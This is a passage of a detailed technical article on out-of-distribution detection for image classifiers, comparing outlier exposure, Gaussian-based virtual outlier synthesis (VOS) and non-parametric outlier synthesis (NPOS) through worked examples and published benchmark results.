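# Non-parametric outlier synthesis for out-of-distribution detection

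## Out-of-distribution detection and the need for outliers to train on

Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) is a way of training a classifier to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A classifier learns from examples of some distribution, the in-distribution (ID) data. In use, it will eventually receive inputs from outside that distribution, usually from classes missing from its training set. OOD detection means flagging those inputs so that a person or a fallback procedure can deal with them.

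For example, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 photographed cases of skin disease from clinics in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six common conditions had at least 100 cases each, enough to train on. Another 199 conditions were too rare, some with a single case. Together, the rare conditions made up about a fifth of all cases in the data that the group drew on. A classifier trained on the 26 common conditions will return one of them even when given a photograph of something else, perhaps with a high probability. An out-of-distribution detector running beside it could make the system abstain and pass the case to a clinician.

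### Why a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

For each of its K classes a network computes a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits a₁, …, a_K into probabilities:

q_k(x) = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

The softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these classes". The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Because the exponential grows fast, small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

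Besides the softmax, the training objective is also a problem, because it rewards a network only for telling its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. They also trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between representations did barely better than chance.

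Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, a very common family. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α drives the network's confidence towards 100%. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Once α is large enough, αx stays in one region, where each logit has the form s_k·α + c_k. If the slopes s_k meet the condition, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows linearly with α, which pushes the confidence towards 100%. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so, as Hein et al. point out, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum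 and a maximum.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ID inputs, even when both values are high. Most detectors therefore use confidence to rank inputs, which can work even when it is misleading as a probability.

### Scores, embeddings and level sets

A detector usually consists of a score S(x) and a threshold λ. In Tao and colleagues' convention, a high score means "ID-like", and the detector accepts x as ID when S(x) ≥ λ. The simplest score is the model's confidence, measured as the maximum softmax probability.

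Other scores use the embedding h(x), the vector that the last layer before classification produces for each input. The space of these vectors is the feature space. Training tends to gather the embeddings of each class together, so the distance from a new embedding to those of the training data can serve as a score.

Behind both kinds of score stands a statistical idea. Let p(x) be the density of the ID data, high where such data are common and low where they are rare. Tao and colleagues describe OOD detection as estimating the lower level set

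L = {x : p(x) ≤ β}

and counting x as OOD exactly when it lies in L. The threshold β is the value at which 5% of the ID data fall inside L. The bell curve shows what this means in one dimension. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that about 95% of a standard normal distribution lies between −1.96 and 1.96. At those two points the density is about 0.058, so β = 0.058, and the lower level set consists of the two tails.

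By construction, such a detector rejects one ID input in twenty. It also does not distinguish rare ID inputs from OOD inputs. If the ID data are cats, a dog is OOD and a LaPerm, an uncommon cat breed, is ID, yet both may lie where the density is low. The detector misses OOD inputs that lie where the density is high, like the dogs among the cats above.

### Measuring a detector

Most papers on OOD detection report two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more ID-like than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

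Suppose a detector gives these made-up scores to 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs:

| Inputs | Scores, lowest first |
|---|---|
| ID (20) | 0.40, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.78, then thirteen above 0.90 |
| OOD (20) | sixteen below 0.40, then 0.64, 0.66, 0.76, 0.90 |

The threshold has to be 0.62 to accept 95% of the ID inputs (19 of 20). Four of the 20 OOD inputs score higher, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the fraction of the 400 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. The OOD input scores higher in 18 pairs, so AUROC is 382/400, or 95.5%.

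OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), instead treats OOD inputs as the positive class when computing FPR95. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. With the scores above, catching 19 of the 20 OOD inputs means flagging every input that scores 0.76 or lower. This also flags six ID inputs, so FPR95 is 30%. AUROC is still 95.5%, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change it. Comparing FPR95 figures from different papers therefore requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

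Results also depend on how closely the OOD test inputs resemble the ID data. Near-OOD inputs are similar to it and hard to detect, while far-OOD inputs are plainly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, OpenOOD's near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects but of different kinds. Its far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, a much larger photograph collection, are too varied to divide the test sets by content in this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how badly existing detectors did on them. The rare skin conditions are near-OOD, while a photograph of something other than skin would be far-OOD.

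### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training never penalises confidence on unfamiliar inputs, since the training set contains none. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, put some in. Their method, outlier exposure, takes a large auxiliary dataset of outliers and trains the classifier to minimise

E_ID[ −log q_y(x) ] + w · E_out[ H(U, q(x′)) ]

The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over ID examples x with correct class y. The second term averages H(U, q) over outliers x′, and w sets its weight. H(U, q) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over the K classes and the classifier's prediction, which equals −(1/K) times the sum of the logarithms of the K predicted probabilities. It is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.15 when the classifier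 gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. Training therefore pushes predictions on outliers towards the uniform distribution.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied this as a short fine-tuning of a finished classifier, with w = 0.5 for images. They chose w so that accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. FPR95, here the rate of false alarms on known-class inputs when 95% of outliers are detected, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test inputs. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at flagging emojis after exposure to natural photographs.

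The training outliers had to be varied. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 barely improved. Artificial outliers also did poorly. A classifier trained on images distorted with noise quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Another test used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images, to create outliers near the classifier's decision boundary. This gave an FPR95 of 37.3% on CIFAR-10, worse than the plain baseline's 32.3%, and fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers lowered it to 11.8%. The early evidence therefore favoured real outliers over artificial ones, at least when the artificial ones were images.

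Suitable real outliers can be hard to get. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sound recordings, where hours of normal running are easy to collect but auxiliary data may be scarce. Real outliers are sometimes easier to find in medicine, and Roy and colleagues trained on real rare cases. But several board-certified dermatologists labelled each case in their data, which is expensive, and a new condition can still appear that resembles none of those cases.

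A large outlier set can still be unsuitable. For near-OOD problems, *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even a carefully chosen collection may miss fine distinctions, and that accommodating it can reduce accuracy on the known classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that if all the outliers come from another dataset, a model can learn the differences between the two datasets instead of what marks an unknown class. In one experiment in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), 100 ImageNet-1K classes served as ID data and 800 others as outliers, and standard outlier exposure still had an FPR95 of 69.17%.

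According to *AOE* (2026), the uniform target shrinks the classifier's margins too far, which limits how well ID and OOD inputs can be separated. Li and colleagues go further and argue that outlier exposure does not fix the basic fault, because being unsure which known class an input belongs to is different from the input coming from another distribution. That seems right in principle, but outlier exposure still produces large gains on CIFAR-10. Some gains elsewhere may be inflated. In the first version of OpenOOD, classes among the training outliers overlapped with classes in the OOD test sets, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

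### Making outliers instead of collecting them

Researchers were generating artificial outliers well before deep learning became dominant. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys methods going back to 2001, when Tax and Duin drew points uniformly from a sphere around the data, and Fan and colleagues made artificial anomalies for detecting network intrusions. With artificial outliers as a second class, any two-class classifier can learn the boundary of the real data without estimating the whole density. If the outliers are uniform over the space, the boundary converges to a density level set as the amount of data grows.

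However, uniform outliers fail in high dimensions. Suppose the ID data fill the middle 90% of the range of every attribute. With two attributes, 81% of uniform draws land inside that box. With 100 attributes, about 3 in 100,000 do. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and practically every random draw is static, too far from any photograph to help determine where the boundary should be.

Later methods therefore generated outliers close to the data. In 2007 Bánhalmi and colleagues identified boundary points, those that a plane can separate from their k nearest neighbours, and used them to move other points outwards. In 2016 Neugebauer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to normal points and kept only the results that were far enough from every normal point. NPOS (2023) combines ideas similar to both. Steinbuss and Böhm also compared many of the older generators. The best had a median Matthews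 correlation of 0.49, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and two had a median of 0. No generator was best for every dataset, and detection tended to get worse as the number of attributes grew.

NPOS and its immediate predecessor synthesize outliers in feature space instead of as images, which Tao and colleagues call more tractable. A useful artificial image has to look like a photograph of something, and the generator that Hendrycks and colleagues tried could not reliably produce images for their larger datasets. An outlier in feature space is a vector with a few hundred or a few thousand coordinates. It has to be in the right place, but a random draw produces it with very little computation, and nobody needs to know which image, if any, would map to it.

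Artificial outliers created in the embedding space depend on the network's features. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on labelled ID and OOD embeddings from several ImageNet networks, and even this classifier could not separate the two cleanly on the harder test sets. If a network maps dogs into the middle of its cat cluster, an artificial vector at the edge of that cluster will not separate them unless training on it also changes the features. Finding the edge also requires an estimate of where the ID embeddings are dense. VOS, the predecessor, gets that estimate by fitting Gaussian distributions to the classes.

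## Outliers drawn from fitted Gaussian distributions

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced virtual outlier synthesis in *VOS* and designed it first for object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. For a box b in an image x, the network computes an embedding h(x, b), here a vector of 1,024 numbers. VOS treats the embeddings of each class as draws from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and samples outliers from the low-density outer part of that distribution. In image classification, the box is the whole image.

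### From a queue of embeddings to a set of outliers

A network's features change throughout training, so VOS keeps a queue of recent embeddings for each class. At every training step, new embeddings replace the same number of old ones in their class's queue. Du and colleagues used queues of 1,000 embeddings for one dataset and 300 for another, in which some classes had few boxes.

From the N embeddings in the queues, N_k of them in class k, VOS computes a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix:

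μ_k = (1/N_k) · [sum of h_i over the examples i of class k]

Σ = (1/N) · [sum of (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ over all classes k and their examples i]

The matrix Σ describes how far embeddings spread around their class means in each direction. All classes share Σ, so their Gaussians differ only in their means.

VOS then draws candidates v from the Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance Σ, and keeps those whose density is below a small threshold ε:

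(2π)^(−m/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−D²/2) < ε, where D² = (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)

Here m is the number of dimensions and D is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from v to the class mean in units of the spread in that direction. Only D differs between candidates, so a candidate's density is below ε when its D is above some cutoff.

In 1,024 dimensions these densities are too small to choose ε by hand, so Du and colleagues drew 10,000 points per class and kept the t least likely, with t = 1. In a check on noisy validation images, FPR95 was 54.69% with t = 1 and 76.25% with t = 10, though it did not rise steadily in between. When Tao and colleagues re-ran VOS for comparison with NPOS, they drew 60,000 points per class and kept the six least likely, to match the number of outliers that NPOS used. This is also one in 10,000, so their outliers came from equally deep in the tail.

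The least likely draws lie slightly further from the mean than the others. For a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly every draw has a D between 30 and 34. The least likely of 10,000 draws typically has a D of about 34.7, only 8% further out than the average draw. That point is at the outer edge of the class if the class is Gaussian, but if the class has heavier tails, many real embeddings lie further out.

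### The energy loss

VOS trains the network to separate these outliers from the ID embeddings by their energy. The last layer turns any vector v into K logits f_1(v), …, f_K(v), even if v comes from no image. The energy is

E(v) = −log( exp f_1(v) + … + exp f_K(v) )

With three classes, the logits 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of −8.0, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give −1.4. An input that strongly activates at least one class therefore has low energy.

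The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. If exp f_y(x) stands for an unnormalised joint density of input x and class y, that sum is an unnormalised density of x, and low energy means high density. Ordinary classification training doesn't guarantee this reading. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy and leaves all the softmax probabilities as they were. VOS therefore adds a loss that acts on the energy directly:

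L_unc = average over outliers of [ −log s(φ(E(v))) ] + average over ID examples of [ −log s(−φ(E(x))) ]

The function s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and φ is a small two-layer network that learns where along the energy scale to put the boundary. This is ordinary two-class training, with outliers on the high side and ID examples on the low side. (Du and colleagues motivate it with a count of points on the wrong side of zero energy. Their printed count has both inequalities reversed, but the smooth loss pushes in the right direction.)

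For object detection, the energy also has a learned weight for each class, because some classes are much more common than others. The total loss is

L_cls + L_loc + β · L_unc

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_loc penalises badly placed boxes, and β = 0.1. The last term enters only after two thirds of training, because the early features do not separate the classes well enough for the Gaussian fit. At test time VOS draws no outliers. It computes s(−φ(E)) for each detected object and accepts the object as ID if the result is high enough.

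### The object-detection result

Du and colleagues trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on two datasets. PASCAL VOC has 20 everyday classes such as person, cat and dining table, with 16,551 training images. BDD-100k has ten classes from driving scenes and 69,853 training images. For OOD images they took subsets of two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, after checking by hand that no known class appeared in them. Every object that the detector reported in those images therefore counted as OOD. None of the methods in the comparison used real outliers:

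| ID data | OOD images | Lowest FPR95 among the other methods | FPR95 with VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO | 56.89% (energy score) | 47.53% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 57.41% (CSI) | 51.33% |
| BDD-100k | MS-COCO | 47.10% (CSI) | 44.27% |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages | 37.06% (CSI) | 35.54% |

The energy score is the energy of a detector trained without outliers, and CSI is a contrastive training method that uses rotated images. Detection of the known classes did not get worse, as mean average precision, the usual measure, went from 48.7 to 48.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 31.2 to 31.3 on BDD-100k. Over three runs, the standard deviation of VOS's FPR95 was between 1.6 and 2.9 points, so the gains on PASCAL VOC are clear, but those on BDD-100k could partly be chance.

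Du and colleagues also tried other kinds of outlier in the same set-up, with PASCAL VOC as ID data and MS-COCO as OOD data. VOS had an AUROC of 88.70%. Images from a GAN gave 83.67%, and Gaussian noise unrelated to the data gave 85.98%, which is surprisingly close to VOS. Adding Gaussian noise to ID embeddings gave only 68.02%. NPOS also adds noise to ID embeddings, but only to selected ones, and it filters the results afterwards. Outlier exposure with real images reached 90.18%, so VOS came within 1.5 points of real outliers in this test.

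These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because flaws in the benchmark were found later. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people and dining tables in the OOD images despite the manual check. When a detector correctly accepts such a person as ID, the benchmark counts a false positive. The benchmark also ignores every image in which the detector reports nothing. With BDD-100k as ID data, this excluded 59% of the OpenImages set for the plain detector and 54% for the one trained with VOS. The two detectors were therefore scored on different sets of objects, and neither was penalized for unknown objects it did not detect.

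### Where a Gaussian misplaces the edge

Tao and colleagues call the Gaussian assumption strong and restrictive. Two of them, Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, had co-written the VOS paper. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), also presents NPOS as a relaxation of this assumption.

Suppose a class called "crane" contains both birds and building machines, and embeddings have one dimension. Half of the class lies around −4 and half around +4, each half with a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian fitted to the whole class has a mean of 0, where there are no cranes. Its variance is 4² + 0.5² = 16.25, which gives a standard deviation of 4.03.

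| Position | Density of the fitted Gaussian | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fitted mean) | 0.099 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| −4 or +4 (the cluster centres) | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| −15.7 or +15.7 (the least likely of 10,000 draws) | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

The fitted Gaussian is densest in the empty region between the two clusters, where its density is 1.6 times that at the cluster centres. About 38% of its samples fall between −2 and +2, where a queue of 1,000 real embeddings would usually contain none. These samples would make useful outliers, but VOS discards them because their density under the fitted Gaussian is too high. It instead keeps samples near ±15.7, more than 20 cluster standard deviations from the nearest cluster. As a result, the network is not trained to treat an input mapped to 0 as unfamiliar.

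That calculation used a separate variance for the class. With a shared covariance, one badly fitted class also affects the others. If there are nine more classes of equal size, each a single cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled standard deviation is 1.36. The outliers for those nine classes then land about 5.3 from their means. This is more than ten of their own standard deviations, too far out to mark the edges of the classes. The outliers for "crane" now lie just beyond its two clusters, but there are still none in the gap between them.

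A class whose embeddings form a single connected group can also have a shape that a Gaussian fits poorly. For example, the embeddings might lie evenly along the upper half of a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin if one feature of the object, such as its viewing angle, varied smoothly. Their mean would then be at height 0.64 on the vertical axis, inside the curve. The fitted Gaussian would give a point at height 0.4 on that axis a higher density than any point on the curve, although the nearest embedding is 0.6 away.

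Even if every class is Gaussian, VOS still has to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which has 524,800 separate entries in 1,024 dimensions. The 1,000 embeddings in one queue are too few to estimate a matrix for their class alone, because they vary in at most 999 directions around their mean and the matrix would have no inverse. Pooling the classes helps, but ten queues of 300 provide only 3,000 embeddings. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, a standard result from random matrix theory implies that the estimated variances would range from about 0.17 to 2.5. Samples from the fitted Gaussian would then spread too little in some directions and too much in others. With 20 queues of 1,000, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 1.5. Du and colleagues saw some benefit from longer queues, with FPR95 on the noisy validation images falling from 68.42% with queues of 50 to 54.69% with queues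 of 1,000, though again not steadily.

How far real features depart from the Gaussian assumption depends on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the embeddings of ImageNet classifiers with samples from Gaussians fitted to them. In SwinV2-B, a widely used network, the lengths of the embeddings had heavy tails and varied much more than in the samples, both within and between classes. The spread also differed from class to class, so a shared covariance fitted poorly. Another network, trained with a particular recipe of image augmentation and regularisation, had embeddings that were close to Gaussian. None of these networks was trained with VOS, so the finding applies to VOS only by analogy. Heavy tails would still leave real embeddings further out than a synthesised outlier with a D of 34.7.

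Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted VOS outliers for CIFAR-10 and observed that some may lie inside ID clusters. Their plot is a two-dimensional t-SNE projection, which can distort distances, and a similar projection in the VOS paper shows the outliers near the edge of their class. I would not put much weight on either plot. But the sampling rule does allow such errors because it compares each candidate only with the Gaussian of its own class, so a point that is very unlikely under the cat Gaussian can still lie among the dog features.

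### The case for a parametric model

Fitting a Gaussian takes little compute. VOS needs only the class means and one covariance matrix, and drawing samples from the result is routine. In practice, however, VOS trains only slightly faster than NPOS. Tao and colleagues measured training times of 30.0 minutes for VOS and 30.8 minutes for NPOS on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

VOS also has fewer settings than NPOS. The user chooses the length of the queues, how many draws to make and keep, the weight β and when to start using outliers. NPOS needs most of these, plus a number of neighbours, a width for the noise and a number of boundary samples. VOS still needs tuning, since Du and colleagues found that a large weight such as β = 0.5 ruined the detector.

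The best argument for a parametric model is that its estimates may vary less from sample to sample, because every data point contributes to each of them, although a rough model also has a bias that more data cannot remove. With 50 embeddings in one dimension, the standard deviation of a fitted Gaussian will typically be off by about 10%, while a density estimate based on a point's ten nearest neighbours will typically be off by about a third, because it depends on only ten of the embeddings. If the class is roughly bell-shaped, the Gaussian can easily be the better choice. In many dimensions, this advantage depends on keeping the number of parameters down, which is why the classes share a covariance.

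Müller and Hein's results support this argument, at least for scoring test inputs. They rescaled every embedding to length 1, which made the features of most networks more nearly Gaussian, then scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. FPR95 averaged 34.9% over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD test sets, against 42.5% without the rescaling and 48.9% for a nearest-neighbour score. The rescaled Gaussian beat the nearest-neighbour score on all 44 models. But a score only has to rank test inputs, and a Gaussian that ranks them well can still produce outliers at the wrong distance, as the pooled covariance did for the nine single-cluster classes.

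## Finding the edge of the data with nearest-neighbour distances

NPOS finds the sparse parts of a class from the distances between embeddings, without fitting a distribution to the class. A point whose neighbours are all far away probably lies where data are rare.

### From distance to density

Let r_k(x) be the distance from a point x to its k-th nearest neighbour among n data points in d dimensions. The ball of that radius around x contains k of the n points, so it should hold about k/n of the probability. Its volume is V_d · r_k(x)^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Dividing the probability by the volume gives the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) density estimate:

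p̂(x) = k / (n · V_d · r_k(x)^d)

Yadav and Vijay, in *Certified Interpolation Oversampling*, credit the formula to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965). The ball is smaller where the data are denser, so nobody has to choose its size in advance.

Strictly speaking, p̂(x) estimates the average density inside the ball, which can differ from the density at its centre. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, point out that the difference can be large in the tails of a distribution, where the balls are big. For distributions confined to a bounded region, they prove that the total error is at most a constant times

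(k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2)

The first term comes from balls that are too large, and the second comes from chance variation when k is small. With 600 points in 512 dimensions and k = 300, the first term is 0.999, and reducing k to 1 only lowers it to 0.988. Zhao and Lai also prove that in the worst case no other estimator improves much on this. So with a few hundred embeddings per class, no method is guaranteed to estimate the density accurately without further assumptions about the data.

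### Why the ranking is enough

The value of the estimate p̂ is useless in 512 dimensions. Doubling r_k divides it by 2^512, or about 10^154, and even a 1% error in r_k changes it by a factor of about 160. V_512 itself is about 10^−380, which is too small for an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number.

For fixed k, n and d, a larger distance r_k to the k-th nearest neighbour always means a smaller density estimate p̂, so sorting points by r_k also sorts them by estimated density. NPOS only needs the embeddings with the largest r_k, and it never computes p̂. Yadav and Vijay also use neighbour distances directly, because r_k^d causes numerical problems even in moderate dimensions.

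A theoretical argument also supports relying on ranks. In *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, Zhao and Saligrama (2009) score a new point by the fraction of training points whose own k-NN distance is at least as large as the new point's. They flag the point if the fraction is 5% or less. With a suitable k and a smooth enough density, this score converges to an ideal p-value as the data grow. If the anomalies are spread uniformly, flagging low scores then becomes the most powerful test possible at a 5% false-alarm rate. This result applies in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not guarantee a good ranking from 600 points.

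### The k-NN distance as a detector

NPOS took the k-NN distance from a method for scoring test inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) pools the embeddings of all training images, regardless of class, and scores a test image by its distance to the k-th nearest embedding. If that distance is small, the image is classified as ID.

The motivation for using the k-NN distance was the same as for NPOS. Sun and colleagues applied a statistical test of normality to the embeddings of each class, and every class failed. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 averaged 29.15% with the k-NN distance and 37.94% with the Mahalanobis distance for the same network. After contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of a class together, it was 11.07% for k-NN and 16.52% for a Gaussian method.

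Sun and colleagues divide every embedding by its length before measuring distances, which lowered FPR95 by 61 points on ImageNet-1K. ID embeddings tend to be longer than OOD embeddings, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two vectors of length 12 at an angle of 30° are 6.2 apart, while two vectors of length 3 at 60° are only 3 apart. After normalisation the distances are 0.52 and 1, so the pair with more similar directions is closer. Müller and Hein later improved Gaussian scoring by normalising embeddings first, which suggests that normalisation accounts for much of the nearest-neighbour method's performance.

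### How NPOS selects boundary samples

NPOS uses the same distance during training, on the training data themselves:

1. Divide each new embedding by its length and put it in the queue of its class, where it replaces an old one.
2. For every embedding in a queue, compute the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in that queue.
3. In each class, take the m embeddings with the largest distances as boundary samples.

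NPOS then adds noise to the boundary samples and filters the results to get its outliers.

Suppose a class has five embeddings on a line, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, and k = 2, not counting the point itself:

| Point | Two nearest other points | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.6 |

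With m = 1, the only boundary sample is the isolated point at 2.0. With m = 3, the boundary samples also include 0 and 0.6, the two ends of the group. A larger m would also include points from the middle of the group.

Tao and colleagues' printed formula measures distances within a set that includes the point itself, so if it is taken literally, each point is its own first neighbour. All four grouped points would then have a distance of 0.2, and the ends would no longer stand out. But when k is in the hundreds, counting one extra neighbour makes no practical difference.

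### What the published settings measure

For networks trained from scratch, Tao and colleagues list these settings:

| ID data | Queue per class | k | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| ImageNet-100 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |

On CIFAR, then, the k-th neighbour is about the median point of the class by distance, so r_k is the radius of a ball that holds about half of the class. Sun and colleagues' argument that the k-NN distance recovers the density requires k/n to shrink towards zero. In their CIFAR-10 experiments k/n was 0.001 (k = 50 among 50,000 embeddings), while in NPOS it is 0.5.

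*Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) better describes such a large radius. It holds k/n fixed and interprets distances of this kind as the distance from a point to "the bulk of the mass". This suggests that, at the published settings, NPOS selects embeddings more for being far from the bulk of their class than for being in locally sparse places, though Tao and colleagues themselves present the k-NN distance as a heuristic substitute for the density.

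The difference matters when a class has several clusters. Suppose the "crane" class now has 420 birds around −4 and 180 machines around +4 in the queue, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each machine has only 179 others in its cluster, so its 300th nearest neighbour must be a bird. Even a machine at the centre of its cluster has a k-NN distance of about 7.7. A bird three standard deviations out, on the side away from the machines, has a distance of only about 1.8, although the density there is nearly 40 times lower than at the centre of the machine cluster. All 180 machines therefore become boundary samples, along with 20 birds, and NPOS would place outliers around typical machines.

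With 310 birds and 290 machines, the 200 boundary samples would be the 200 machines furthest from the birds. None would border the gap between the clusters, where VOS also fails to put outliers. A small k such as 10 would select points from both edges of both clusters.

If a class forms a single round cluster, the points far from the bulk of the data are also those where the density is low. NPOS trains its embeddings to gather around one prototype per class, which brings them closer to this case. So the large k probably does little harm when training makes every class compact, but it is riskier for a class that stays split into subtypes.

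A large k also has the advantage that the error in r_k at the data points shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, which Gu and colleagues show for a fixed k/n under mild conditions. A few hundred embeddings, too few to estimate density reliably, can therefore still give a reliable distance from the bulk.

A more local measure does not necessarily detect outliers better. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Gu and colleagues give an example where plain k-NN distances miss anomalies close to a tight group of normal points, but LOF is suited to finding them. However, in Sun and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 embeddings, LOF had an FPR95 of 40.06%, compared with 11.07% for the k-NN distance.

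The number of boundary samples is also surprisingly large. Tao and colleagues define the OOD region so that it contains 5% of the ID data, which would be 30 of 600 embeddings, but they take 200, a third of the class. In two dimensions, many of these would be well inside the class. The choice is less odd in high dimensions because distances from the centre hardly vary, as with the VOS draws. For a Gaussian in 512 dimensions, the farthest third of the points starts little more than 1% beyond the average distance.

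### How much the settings matter

Tao and colleagues varied the settings on ImageNet-100, using an image network from CLIP, a model pre-trained on pictures and their captions. They report an FPR95 of 5.76% for the main version, but the mean over five runs was 7.43%. The standard deviation was 0.8 points, so differences of a point or two between single runs may be chance.

| Boundary samples per class (m) | FPR95 |
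|---|---|
| 100 | 10.63% |
| 150 | 9.94% |
| 200 | 8.52% |
| 250 | 7.41% |
| 300 | 6.12% |
| 350 | 8.77% |
| 400 | 7.43% |

As m grows from 100 to 300, NPOS's FPR95 falls steadily from 10.63% to 6.12%, a drop more than five times the standard deviation between runs. Beyond 300 there is no clear trend. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that NPOS is not sensitive to m therefore seems too strong. A small set of only the most remote embeddings seems to work worse than a large one, perhaps because it leaves much of the edge without outliers.

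The length of the queue had less effect:

| Queue per class | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.18% |
| 1,500 | 5.76% |
| 2,000 | 6.76% |
| 2,500 | 8.75% |
| 3,000 | 7.57% |

The two longest queues gave the worst results, although Tao and colleagues argue that a long queue makes the density estimate more accurate. This may be because a longer queue contains more repeated images and older embeddings, which differ from those the network would now produce. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so even a queue of 600 must hold some images more than once, embedded at different points in training.

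Tao and colleagues tried values of k from 100 to 500 and again found little sensitivity. If the queue held 1,500 embeddings, as in their best run, these values covered 7% to 33% of a class. They did not test a more local distance, such as k = 10, so the experiment does not show whether NPOS would benefit from one.

Tao and colleagues also compared measuring distances within each class with measuring them across all classes together. A cat embedding that lies among the dogs is far from other cats, so the class-conditional version of NPOS selects it as a boundary sample. The pooled version does not, because the embedding has many close neighbours of other classes. The class-conditional version can therefore place outliers inside another class, as VOS can. It still had the lower FPR95, 5.76% against 7.99%, and did better on all four OOD test sets. But 7.99% is within one standard deviation of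 the 7.43% that the class-conditional version averaged over five runs, so it is fair to call the two results similar, as Tao and colleagues do.

### Mislabelled and rare examples

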